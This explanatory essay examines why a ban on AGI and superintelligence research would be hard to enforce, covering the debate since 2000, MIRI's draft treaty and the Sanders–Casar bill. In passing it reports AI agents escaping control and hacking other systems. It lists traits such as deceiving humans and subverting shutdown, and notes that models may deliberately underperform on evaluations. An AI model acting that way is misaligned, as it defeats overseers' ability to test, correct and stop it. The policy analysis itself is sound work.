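# Why a legal ban on AGI research would be hard to enforce

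## What a ban on AGI research would cover and why critics call it unenforceable

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs at about human level across nearly all cognitive tasks, including tasks its makers did not prepare it for. Researchers have no agreed test for it. A ban on AGI research would be a law or treaty that forbids people to work towards such a system. Supporters of a ban mostly worry that AGI would lead to superintelligence, AI substantially better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, which they fear nobody could control. Critics, some of whom share this fear, say no government could enforce a ban. They argue that researchers need little more than computers, that rival states would continue in secret, and that inspectors could not tell a forbidden program from an ordinary one by reading its code.

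That objection is about twenty-five years old. Its strength depends on exactly what the law forbids, and explaining this requires a little background on how AI systems are developed.

### What there is to forbid

A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large collection of numbers called parameters that determine the model's output for each input. During training, a program runs data through the network and adjusts the parameters a little at a time until the outputs improve. Inference is running the finished model, as when a chatbot answers a question. The model's capability depends on computation (measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations), the algorithms for building and training the network, and the data. These can partly substitute for one another; for example, a better algorithm achieves the same capability with less computation.

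A law could ban deployment, possession, large training runs or research. Deployment means putting a system to work, usually for customers, and is the easiest of the four to detect. International law already has a roughly similar ban in the Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons, which forbids states to use such lasers or transfer them to others. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) notes that the protocol does not try to stop anyone from testing such a weapon or making one by accident. That may be enough for a weapon that does harm only when a soldier fires it. Supporters of an AGI ban fear a system that could do harm before anyone deploys it, so they want the law to cover earlier stages too.

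Possession means holding a finished model, which is a file that its owner can copy. A large training run for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips. Research covers any work that improves the next training run, such as designing a new network structure or finding a better way to prepare data, and some of it needs only a skilled person and a modest experiment.

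Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley that has long warned about superintelligence, reject capping computation while leaving research alone. Training runs are much easier to see than research, and they call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea", but their main concern is that a fixed cap would not hold capability still. By the estimate they use, the number of operations needed to reach a given capability has fallen by about two-thirds each year. If that continued for four years, developers who stayed within a fixed cap could build models that today take 81 times as much computation. To prevent this, the authorities would have to lower the cap by two-thirds every year and monitor ever smaller clusters of chips, and eventually home computers.

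Progress also comes in jumps. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the required computation by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of progress, and another such jump could come with little warning. A different approach might need far less computation. The threefold figure is an average from years when laboratories had more and more chips for experiments, so progress under a cap might well be slower. But even a gain of 1.5-fold a year compounds to a factor of five in four years, so a cap on computation alone would work only temporarily while research continued.

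### The argument from 2000 to 2014

The modern debate dates from an essay in the magazine *Wired* by Joy (2000), a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems. He discussed genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics, in which he included machines that might rival and replace people. He concluded that humanity should relinquish the most dangerous technologies "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". His model was the American decision to abandon biological weapons.

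He also recognized that enforcement would be hard. Nuclear technology, he wrote, had separated fairly well into commercial and military uses, and bomb tests gave off radioactivity that others could measure. The newer technologies did not divide that way, and ideas, unlike uranium, "can be freely copied". He argued that the harder it is to tell relinquished work from legitimate work, the harder it is to verify that anyone has stopped. He thought verification would need a system like the one for biological weapons but on an unprecedented scale, covering cyberspace as well as laboratories, and scientists willing to inform on their employers. He called the problem difficult but not unsolvable.

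Others thought he had conceded the case. Max More (2000), in *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future*, pointed out that the world had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are comparatively easy to detect, and asked how anyone could stop "all companies, all governments, all hidden groups". He thought coercion would only turn a utopian fantasy into a "frightening dystopia". Ray Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, supported a narrower form of relinquishment. He argued that a ban on a whole field would drive the work underground and leave the expertise to the least responsible people, and that giving up technological advance would be "economic suicide" for whoever tried it.

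Kurzweil's alternative was "fine-grained" relinquishment, such as a guideline asking nanotechnologists not to build machines that can replicate themselves in a natural environment. One can check compliance with that guideline by examining whether a machine copies itself. A fine-grained ban on AGI research would need a similarly testable criterion, but Kurzweil did not offer one for machine intelligence.

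Over the following decade, other writers supplied reasons. Hughes (2007), in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*, accepted that the dangers were real, including those from intelligent machines, but held that moratoria "cannot and will not be implemented". He argued that the technologies are dual-use, with both harmless and dangerous applications, and that states would not give up the cures and cheap energy they could bring. States also could not safely drop defensive research while others might cheat, as the Soviet Union did when it secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after the 1972 convention. Hughes wanted a global regulator with power to inspect and punish, but admitted that neither the United States nor Russia had accepted "anytime, anywhere" inspections even of nuclear sites. This is a problem for his proposal, since a strong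 regulator would need much the same inspections as a ban.

The law professor John McGinnis's main objection to a ban, in *Accelerating AI* (2010), was rivalry between countries. Computing power matters so much to modern armies, he reasoned, that a country obeying a ban would give an advantage to those that did not, and so empower "the worst nations on earth". Even a government that obeyed the ban, he thought, would struggle to stop individuals from doing research. He proposed public funding for safe AI instead.

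Goertzel and Pitt (2012) gave a fuller version of this argument in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*. They were building an open-source AGI system themselves, so they had a stake in the answer, but their reasoning can be judged separately from that. They considered a ban passed before an "AGI Sputnik" moment, an achievement that makes human-level AI look near to the public and to politicians. Such a ban would have to separate AGI research from the ordinary AI inside search engines, trading systems and military logistics. They doubted that anyone could write such a rule, since a workshop of about a dozen AGI experts had recently tried to devise tests for progress towards AGI and reached no definitive conclusion. They also asked who would stop a programmer at a hedge fund from replacing the approved statistics with a better learning program.

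A Sputnik moment for AGI would make both its dangers and its potential benefits obvious. Some countries would continue their research, and the technology would advance faster than diplomats could negotiate. Goertzel and Pitt allowed that if progress stalled after the Sputnik moment, there might be time to negotiate something like the nuclear treaties. But foreign governments can detect a nuclear test from a distance, while a country that secretly ignored an AGI ban would be much harder to catch. Goertzel and Pitt also argued that a widely broken ban could be worse than none, because it would shift the research from cooperative countries to rogue ones.

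Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) surveyed this literature in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* and added their own concerns. A single country that refuses to take part might be enough to cause a catastrophe. Persuading governments would not be enough, because researchers who see the rules as a nuisance may follow their letter and ignore their purpose. In the survey's most pessimistic argument, the economist James Miller thought secret development would be so easy that most nations might break a treaty against it, even though all of them would gain from avoiding a race. He also thought a country losing such a race might launch a nuclear first strike.

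Sotala and Yampolskiy still said they were "generally supportive" of regulating research. They noted that many technologies had come under international regulation, and that an AGI arms race was among the worst outcomes they could think of. They did not consider relinquishment "a viable class of proposals", because they knew of no general, multi-use technology that people had successfully given up for good. The two verdicts are closer than they look, because the survey's regulatory proposals include review boards that could completely ban some projects, and a treaty under which states would temporarily prohibit research once a body of experts found enough cause for concern. A long halt with conditions for ending it could count as either regulation or relinquishment, and the survey does not settle whether one could work.

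Many of these early writers also thought a small team might build AGI with modest equipment. Sotala and Yampolskiy mentioned two reasons to doubt this. Cutting-edge research tends to need large investments that others might notice, and the writer Gwern Branwen had suggested that advanced chips come from a few costly factories, which governments could regulate. These were side remarks in 2014, but they matter far more now that frontier training depends on thousands of specialised chips.

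### Why the question returned

In October 2025 tens of thousands of people, including researchers and public figures, signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and keep it under control, and the public firmly supported going ahead. MIRI published its draft treaty the next month. Sotala had been a MIRI researcher when the survey dismissed relinquishment, so in eleven years the institute had gone from doubting that a ban could work to drafting one. In September 2026 two members of the US Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law.

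These texts are meant to prevent superintelligence, but a ban on it also covers AGI research. Scher and colleagues want to halt progress before anyone creates an AGI able to automate AI research, because such a system could quickly lead to superintelligence. They also say nobody knows where the point of no return lies, so their draft forbids both creating superintelligence and activities that "materially advance toward" it.

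The draft puts the United States and China at the head of a coalition that other states can join. The two form an Executive Council, which acts by consensus, and each can veto the decisions of a technical body that coordinates restrictions and verification. Nobody may use more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train a new model, and runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and monitoring. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the limit. Members locate existing AI chips, track new ones and keep all but small clusters in monitored facilities. They also restrict research that would advance AI towards superintelligence or make violations harder to detect, and they monitor compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. States outside the coalition lose access to AI chips and the equipment for making them, and projects that continue face sanctions and eventually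 more forceful disruption. People could keep using existing AI services. The halt would last until the world had a trusted way to build superintelligence safely, possibly for decades. Scher and colleagues believe the design would have been technically sufficient in 2025, but they concede that the political will is missing and that further advances in AI could weaken it.

### How the objections compound

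Critics argue that such a ban would be unenforceable because no clear line separates AGI research from other work on computers, states and firms have strong reasons to break the rule, and outsiders have weak means of catching them.

Vague terms, rivalry between governments and hidden research might each be manageable alone, but together they make a ban hard to enforce. Parties who trust each other can live with a vague rule, and rivals can keep a bargain when each sees what the other is doing. But suppose a government laboratory is looking for a cheaper way to train models. It can tell an inspector that the work is meant to cut the cost of medical software, and where the rule is vague, the inspector may be unable to show otherwise. The rival government knows this, so it learns little from a clean inspection report and has to guess whether the laboratory is complying.

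Even supporters of a ban expect governments to suspect each other of cheating. If states volunteered their chips for monitoring, Scher and colleagues write, China would assume that the United States was hiding some, and the United States would assume the same of China. A government that believes its rival is cheating has more reason to cheat too. They also expect leaders to weigh the risk that someone's covert project succeeds against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. A more precise definition of what is banned would partly address this problem, because an inspector could then prove a violation and governments would have less to guess about.

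## How a law could define the AI it forbids

A speed limit is easy to enforce because it applies before a crash, police can measure speed from the roadside, and drivers can check their speedometers. It is also crude, since some drivers who break it are being careful on empty roads, while some who obey it are driving dangerously in the rain.

A definition of forbidden AI would need similar properties. It would have to apply before the harm occurs, since supporters of a ban think the harm might be irreversible. An outsider would have to be able to measure whether a system meets the definition without taking the developer's word. Anyone who could go to prison under it would need fair notice of what is illegal, and American courts can strike down a criminal law that ordinary people cannot understand. The definition should also cover the dangerous systems without covering too many harmless ones.

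Legislators and campaigners have tried to define forbidden AI in five ways: by the outcome it might cause, its overall capability, particular traits that serve as warning signs, the developer's purpose, or inputs such as the computation used in training. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act uses versions of all of these except purpose, so it is a useful example of how they work in a law with criminal penalties.

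### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The sponsors announced the bill on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September as S. 5493. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar from the day of the announcement, gives two definitions of superintelligence, and a system need meet only one. The first covers a system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" abilities that "match or exceed" those of humans across "a broad range of domains or tasks". The second covers a system able to bring about "the disempowerment of humanity" by its own planning and action, for example by toppling or "undermining" the US government.

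The bill's wording seems to have changed before it was introduced. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes the introduced bill as covering a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. The Associated Press report in Fortune, *Bernie Sanders bill would ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), also has "exceeds" where the summary had "match or exceed". If these accounts are exact, the difference is large, because AI that matches people across domains is AGI. The summary's definition would ban AGI outright, while the later one would ban only systems somewhere above that level.

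The bill's list of warning signs closes much of that gap. Del Schlangen, in the magazine *Reason* (November 2026), quotes the introduced text, which defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six and would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displays even one. Deployment includes use inside the company that made the system. The first characteristic listed is "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and another is hacking into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds three more: helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying its own functions. At the announcement, the sponsors also named subverting shutdown commands, which means preventing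 operators from switching the system off.

A separate part of the bill would pause work on advanced AI, which the sponsors' section-by-section summary defines as systems trained with 10²⁵ operations or more. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was staffed and had set clear rules. After that, as Stan explains, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. The bill would therefore permanently ban superintelligence and its precursors, and require licenses for large models that are neither.

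Individuals who break the rules could face up to 20 years in prison, and the government could dissolve companies that do, a punishment the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". Sanders and Casar compare the prison term to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, and they also apply the penalties to attempts to violate or circumvent the rules. According to *Reason*, the criminal penalties also cover reckless violations. In American law, recklessness usually means knowing about a substantial risk and going ahead anyway. A researcher who suspected that a model might have a listed trait and kept training it could therefore commit the crime without wanting to build anything forbidden.

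The sponsors' case for such a wide law rests on events of the preceding months. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), pointed out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all acknowledged cases in which their AI escaped control and hacked into other companies' systems. In one episode, more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI found a way onto the internet and exchanged tens of thousands of messages, and the company took nearly two weeks to notice. The sponsors also quoted Meta's promise to "stop development" if its technology went beyond what it could operate safely, and similar commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. On this view, the bill holds the companies to rules they had already accepted in principle, and it has to cover existing abilities because those are already causing trouble.

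### Defining AI by what it might cause

Some campaigners define the AI they want to ban as any AI that could lead to human extinction. This describes what they fear, but it would be hard for a court to apply. The lawyer Katalina Hernandez (2025), in *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome*, argues that such a definition is legally insufficient because regulation has to act before the harm occurs. Nobody could be prosecuted after an extinction, so a court would have to rule beforehand, when the two sides could offer only competing forecasts of whether a system might cause one.

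Hernandez notes that health and safety law, product liability and export controls already address dangers in advance by imposing liability for risky conditions, whatever the person responsible intended. A factory owner who leaves a saw unguarded, for instance, can be breaking the law before anyone is injured. Hernandez wants AGI law to impose strict liability too, so that the authorities need not prove intent or carelessness. By this argument, nuclear treaties succeeded because they banned concrete precursors, and an AGI ban needs equally precise thresholds. Courts can tolerate vague terms in ordinary crimes, where a mistake does not end civilisation. Hernandez also expects that a ban would probably copy the European Union's AI Act, with civil fines after the event, and that companies would learn to satisfy the measure while defeating its purpose.

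Strict liability removes ignorance as a defense, which matters because AI developers are often surprised by what their models can do. But it would be very unfair if the definition were vague, since a person could go to prison for crossing a threshold that nobody could identify. A law that imposes strict liability therefore also needs a precise threshold.

In the comments on Hernandez's post, one reader hoped that someone would fund lawyers to work with alignment researchers on a viable ban. Another doubted the premise, since most of the proposals they had heard of set limits on training computation or on the number of advanced chips a person may own. Hernandez replied that campaigners should be able, when asked, to name the thresholds and precursor abilities they want prohibited, though they need not write with the precision of a statute. Hernandez compared them to gun-control campaigners,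 who would not have stopped at "we want to ban assault rifles" when legislators asked what to put in the law.

MIRI's draft treaty sets numerical limits on computation, but some legislation defines the AI it forbids by outcomes. The Sanders–Casar clause on the "disempowerment of humanity" avoids the worst problem with this approach because it covers systems that *could* carry out the plan, even if none has done so. It is still very hard to apply. No evaluator can safely run the full test, and a developer can say, probably sincerely, that its system would never manage such a thing. A broad reading would also catch a lot of harmless work. The summary's reference to "undermining" the US government might cover a program that writes unusually persuasive political material, and a looser phrase such as "could cause extinction" might cover software that vaccine researchers use to predict how a virus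 will mutate.

### Defining AI by how capable it is

Capability definitions compare what a system can do with what people can do. Legislators like them partly because they resemble the usual definitions of AGI and superintelligence. S. 2604, a US defence bill from 2025, defines AGI as AI with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks, according to the summary on BillTrack50. Another 2025 Senate bill, from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, concerns systems that operate autonomously for long periods, match or exceed human cognition across most domains, and might modify themselves to escape human control, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel has introduced a private member's bill, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, against "artificial superintelligence systems". Private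 members' bills very rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*.

Loose wording matters more in the Sanders–Casar bill than in the two American bills from 2025, because the Sanders–Casar bill uses almost the same vocabulary to decide who goes to prison. S. 2604 sets up a committee to study AGI until the end of 2027. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would have developers disclose information about their systems to a Department of Energy evaluation programme before deploying them, as MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) explains. If an official misapplied that bill's definition, a company would have some unnecessary paperwork.

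"Human performance" could mean that of a typical adult, a trained professional or the best specialist alive, and a model can pass one of these well before the next. Someone also has to list the "domains or tasks" and decide how to count them. A language model exceeds people at thousands of tasks if translating from French and translating from German count separately, but it scores much lower if all translation counts as one task, the same as caring for a patient or running a building site. A developer who wanted to avoid the ban could argue for the stricter comparison, or sell ten specialist models that together do what one forbidden model would do. A loose reading of "a broad range of tasks" covers the ordinary chatbots people use to draft letters and check homework.

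The phrase "can easily be modified to exhibit" is meant to close some of these loopholes. Developers often train a model to refuse certain requests, but someone with the model file can often undo this with modest further training. A developer could also ship a capable model without the memory, internet access or other tools it needs to use its abilities. Without the modification clause, either product might be legal even though any competent buyer could turn it into the forbidden one.

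If a law forbids models that can "easily" be changed into a banned system, it must specify for whom the change is easy, and when. A change that is easy for a laboratory with 10,000 chips may be impossible for a hobbyist. Changes also become easier as methods improve, so a model could be legal when its developer releases it and illegal two years later because someone else published a better technique, even if the developer did nothing in between. If anyone can download the model's parameters, there would also be no practical way to recall the copies.

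Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, has tried to make the capability approach more precise. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he defines the dangerous kind of AGI as a system that combines high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. Autonomy means acting towards a goal without step-by-step supervision, and generality means working across many kinds of task. People have all three. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins would stay legal because it is highly capable but narrow and passive, and so would a self-driving car, which is autonomous but can only drive.

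Aguirre's definition improves on "a broad range of tasks" because it explains why most useful AI falls outside the ban. It also lets developers comply by leaving out one of the three properties. But each property comes in degrees and has no agreed unit. Autonomy is also easy to add afterwards, since a short program that repeatedly prompts a model for its next step and carries out the output can turn a passive model into an agent. The definition therefore also needs something like the modification clause, which would raise the same problem of what counts as "easily". Aguirre supplements the definition with hard caps on computation, which suggests that the three properties are more useful for explaining what to forbid than for proving that someone has built it.

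### What capability tests can prove

If a law defines the AI it forbids by what the AI can do, evaluators will have to test models for those capabilities. A test can prove that a model has a capability but not that it lacks one, because a model that fails might succeed on another attempt or with different instructions or tools.

Small changes to a test can make a large difference to a model's score. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022), Kojima and colleagues gave a version of GPT-3 a set of arithmetic word problems, and it solved 17.7% of them. When they added the words "Let's think step by step", the same model solved 78.7%. An inspector who had used only the plain questions would have certified it as poor at arithmetic. Evaluators now know many more such techniques, but they cannot test a model with techniques that nobody has found yet.

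Even a test that uses the right method can miss rare successes. If a model can break into a secured computer in 1% of attempts, an evaluator who makes 100 attempts has a 37% chance of seeing only failures (0.99^100). The evaluator would need about 300 straight failures to be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%, and at a 1% rate, someone who later makes 10,000 attempts can still expect about 100 successes. A developer might also train a model to do badly on the official test, and a model that recognises the test might do badly without such training.

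An AI model's results on some tasks are limited evidence of how well it would do on others. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a philosophical paper on how to judge AI, argues that intelligence is not a single quantity that rises evenly. According to the paper, even the most capable systems will sometimes fail at seemingly obvious tasks. Such errors therefore do not show that a system lacks outstanding general intelligence, and excellent results on an IQ test do not show that it has broad abilities outside the test. A court deciding whether a model exceeds humans "in most domains" would get less help from a handful of benchmarks than their precise scores suggest.

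A legislature could define the forbidden AI by a test, banning any model that scores above a stated level on a named set of tasks under a fixed procedure. Developers would then know whether a model was legal, and an outsider could repeat the measurement. But developers would also know exactly which scores to keep down, and the tasks would go out of date.

Another problem is that an evaluator can only test a model that exists. If testing reveals superhuman abilities, the company has already built the forbidden system, and possessing it may also be illegal under the Sanders–Casar bill. The recklessness rule makes this worse, since a company that looks hard for dangerous traits gains knowledge that could make it guilty if it continues. A law could reduce this problem by protecting developers who test early, report at once and stop work.

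### Defining AI by its warning signs

The list of precursor traits is the part of the bill closest to what Hernandez recommends. It attaches liability to a condition that comes before the harm. A demonstration can also prove that a model has a specific ability, such as breaking into a computer, without any argument about what counts as human-level intelligence.

The main objection is that the list already covers AI in everyday use. Schlangen points out in *Reason* that the sponsors' own press release said today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the list. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as models had between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because of AI used in research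 and development. Whether a doubling means that AI has "greatly" accelerated research is debatable, but the bill says "automate *or* greatly accelerate", so prosecutors could show automation instead.

A press release does not bind a court, so a judge might read the trait more narrowly than the sponsors imply, for example by requiring that a system automate the whole research process. Still, Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* reported that leading models can already write and refine their own software, which on a natural reading is a capacity to modify their own functions.

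The sponsors might not see this as a mistake, because they believe current systems are already out of control and would want the law to cover them. Yet Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and expressed excitement about medical breakthroughs, according to Roll Call. The two positions are compatible if developers can keep a model after removing the dangerous ability, and Sanders and Casar's bill would have the new agency supervise such removals. But the agency would then have to certify that the ability is gone, which brings back the problem of testing.

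Read literally, some of the traits also cover software far less advanced than frontier AI. A poker program that bluffs deceives humans, and a spam filter that retrains itself every night modifies its own functions. Software that tries thousands of network settings and keeps the best one automates a piece of AI research, and computer scientists have used such tools for many years. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill avoids this problem by describing systems that have several traits together, which excludes a spam filter because it does not match human cognition in most domains. But a developer can then avoid the ban by leaving out one trait, so a very dangerous hacking system with no other general ability would be legal.

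Developers would look for gaps in the single-trait version too. A company could have a human approve each step of an AI-run experiment and say that the system only assists. The phrase "greatly accelerate" appears intended to prevent this. A company might also divide the work among several models and argue that no single "system" automates research. Casar wants a separate "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs and builds better AI. When asked how the skinny bill would work, Casar pointed to the existing bill, which uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and, as *Reason* notes, never defines it.

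Supporters have a fair answer to the complaint about vagueness. A Resistbot petition, *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, credits the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy with the point that laws routinely regulate categories whose boundaries need expert interpretation, and that by the time anyone can prove a system is superintelligent it may be too late. American drug law, for example, treats a new chemical as illegal if it is "substantially similar" to a banned drug and meant for human consumption, and courts have enforced this for decades. But chemists can at least compare the two molecules. The Supreme Court also held in 2015 that prosecutors must prove that defendants knew what they were dealing with, which makes the vague boundary less unfair. The Sanders–Casar bill requires only recklessness. Expert interpretation might well make its list of traits workable, though the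 bill would probably also need a higher standard of knowledge for prison terms and agency rulings that developers could request in advance.

Other critics share the bill's aim but think it is too broad. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) supports an AI agency and could accept a temporary pause, perhaps of several years, but thinks a permanent ban by one country goes too far. Roll Call reported that Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a group worried about the same risks, praised the sponsors but asked for "a more measured approach".

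### Defining AI by what the developer wants

A law could instead forbid work that aims at AGI. One draft American statute does roughly this, covering any activity intended to develop or train advanced models on broad data with the express or foreseeable aim of matching or surpassing typical human thinking across many kinds of task. The Biological Weapons Convention is a precedent in international law, since it lets states hold dangerous microbes for peaceful purposes and forbids them otherwise.

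A law that defined the banned research by its purpose could apply before any chips were running, and it would spare people who clearly have other aims. Criminal courts could apply it, since juries often infer intent from emails and plans. At present the evidence would be easy to find, because several companies say openly that they are trying to build AGI, but they would stop saying so once the law passed. A laboratory could describe the same project as a better coding assistant. That description might be true, because training a model on a wide range of data tends to give it a wide range of abilities, whether or not its developers intended them.

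The word "foreseeable" lets a court ask what a sensible developer would have expected, whatever the company's documents said. But this turns the purpose test back into a prediction about capability, with all the difficulties of the capability definition. A test based strictly on stated purpose would catch the wrong people. It would cover a student who writes "a step towards AGI" in the introduction to a small experiment, but miss a company with a hundred times the computing power that is careful not to state that aim.

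### Defining AI by what goes into it

Input definitions count what the developer used to make a model, regardless of the model's abilities. The bill's pause on systems at or above 10²⁵ operations is one example, and the limits in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues are another. The European Union's AI Act also presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and gives its developer extra duties.

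A limit on training computation comes closest to a speed limit. A developer can estimate the total from the size of the network and the amount of data, and so know before training a model whether it would be illegal. An outsider can check the estimate against records of the chips used and their running time. A numerical limit also gives people who could face prison much clearer notice than a phrase like "a broad range of tasks".

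The number measures the computation used to train a model, which only roughly tracks danger. DeepSeek-R1 took four times the draft treaty's limit but falls below the bill's. A developer can stay under a limit by adopting the better algorithms that appear each year, by training a small model on the answers of a large one, or by using more computation when the model runs. A huge model that only forecasts the weather would count the same as a general agent unless the law exempted it.

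These faults matter less if the computation threshold decides only which developers need a licence and an inspection. The law could then use specific abilities to decide which models they may keep. The Sanders–Casar bill partly does this with its charters. But its ban on precursor traits has no computation threshold in the published descriptions, so this vaguer rule would apply even to owners of small models.

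OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a useful test case for all five definitions. OpenAI released it the day the senator announced the bill, and its president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Outside estimates put the training computation of GPT-4, an older model from 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which gives a basis for judging Astra's.

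| Definition | Would it cover GPT-6 Astra? | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome: could cause human extinction | Disputed | Forecasts that no court could check in time |
| Capability: exceeds humans in most domains or tasks | Arguable; "matches" would be easier to prove | Which people and which tasks the court picks |
| Precursor traits: shows any one of six | Very probably, on the sponsors' own description of today's models | How narrowly a court reads "automate" |
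| Purpose: aims at human-level general ability | Yes, since OpenAI says it is trying to build AGI | Public statements, which the company could change |
| Inputs: 10²⁵ operations or more in training | Almost certainly | Training records and chip use |

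## Where ordinary computer science becomes AGI research

An inspector can run a finished model to help determine whether it is illegal, but may have only a proposal, some code or a mathematical proof by which to judge research. The effect of that research on AI depends on what other people do with it, perhaps years later. Much of the technology behind today's AI came from people who were working on something else.

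### How AI came to depend on other research

In 2017 eight researchers at Google published the transformer as a better way to translate between languages. They tested it mainly on English to German and English to French. Training their largest translation model took about 2.3 × 10¹⁹ operations, less than 1/400 of the level at which MIRI's draft treaty would require approval, so such a limit would not have stopped the experiment. A reviewer could reasonably have classified the paper as translation research, although its conclusion mentions plans to try the network on images, audio and video. A year later OpenAI used the design in its first GPT model.

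Nvidia designed its early chips to draw video games, which requires doing the same simple arithmetic on many pixels at once. Training a neural network requires similar arithmetic. In 2007 the company released software that let programmers use the chips for other calculations, and scientists began running simulations on them. In 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto used two gaming cards to train AlexNet, the image-recognition model that set off the current boom in neural networks. A government would have had to restrict video game hardware to prevent this work.

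The less visible parts of AI systems have similar histories. An optimiser sets how much each parameter changes at each step of training. Today's optimisers build on a method from a 1951 statistics paper. Adam, which became the usual choice for language models, appeared in 2014 in a paper that tested it on handwritten digits and film reviews. Compilers translate a programmer's code into instructions for a chip. LLVM, which began as a student's compiler project in 2000, now helps translate AI code for Nvidia's hardware.

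Physicists and weather forecasters worked out how to spread a calculation over thousands of processors and add up the partial results quickly. Large training runs add up partial results in this way at every step. In 2016 Google researchers published a way for phones to improve a shared model without sending their users' data to the company. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind adapted this privacy method to train language models on clusters joined by slow connections. The adapted method could help someone train a large model without gathering the chips in one conspicuous building.

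Mathematics can be even harder to classify. Training consists largely of multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers, and the schoolbook method takes about n³ operations for two n-by-n matrices. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes a proof, released by OpenAI on 2 October 2026, that about n^2.25 operations are enough. For 10,000-by-10,000 matrices, this formula gives 10⁹ instead of 10¹². A regulator who read only the headline might have concluded that training was about to become a thousand times cheaper.

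The exponent describes how the work of multiplying matrices grows with their size, but it leaves out a constant multiplier, so a lower exponent does not guarantee a faster program at practical sizes. OpenAI's October proof did not construct an algorithm. Four weeks later, Pass (2026) supplied one in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* and called it "galactic" because its constants are enormous. Such a method is faster only on matrices far larger than anyone uses, and Maier likewise expects no change in practical computing. Even the older, usable methods save little at ordinary sizes. In the forum thread *Asymptotically faster matrix-multiplication algorithms*, one contributor reports that these methods need matrices with a few thousand rows to run more than 10% faster, and about 10,000 rows to run more than 20% faster.

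Unlike the theorem, a much less famous result made training cheaper. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that its AlphaEvolve system had found a better way to divide large matrix multiplications into pieces for the company's chips, which shortened the training of a Gemini model by 1%.

A reviewer who wanted to contain the theorem would also have had very little time, because by the end of November Pass and two other groups of mathematicians had reproduced or extended it with their own arguments. If a later paper shrinks the constants to a practical size, that paper will be the dangerous one, but it may look like a minor technical addition to a published result.

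### Article VIII of the draft treaty

Article VIII of MIRI's draft treaty tries to separate forbidden AI research from the rest of computer science. It restricts four kinds of work:

- better methods for training general-purpose AI, if they would "significantly increase" its capabilities towards superintelligence or "dramatically reduce" the computation needed to develop it
- methods for training on scattered computers that would allow someone to develop superintelligence outside monitored facilities, or training methods designed to get around the treaty's computation limits
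- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

Scher and colleagues include these restrictions reluctantly, because they say bans are not usually the best way to handle a dangerous technology. But they expect better algorithms to undo a cap on computation, and they see plenty of room for improvement because current models need far more data than a person does to learn. The restrictions on chips and on training across scattered sites protect the monitoring, because a data centre with more efficient chips uses less electricity and is easier to hide. They hope for "negligible collateral damage outside of AI" but accept that the restrictions may have to be fairly broad within it.

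The article exempts research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate modelling and robots for particular tasks, as long as it does not advance "general cognitive capabilities". Reviewers would therefore have to tell narrow AI from general AI. Sotala and Yampolskiy used the same division in their survey for simplicity, but warned that the real difference might not be "so clean-cut". They also described a commercial pressure that would blur it further, since narrow systems often need a major redesign for each new task and companies can save a lot of money by making them more adaptable.

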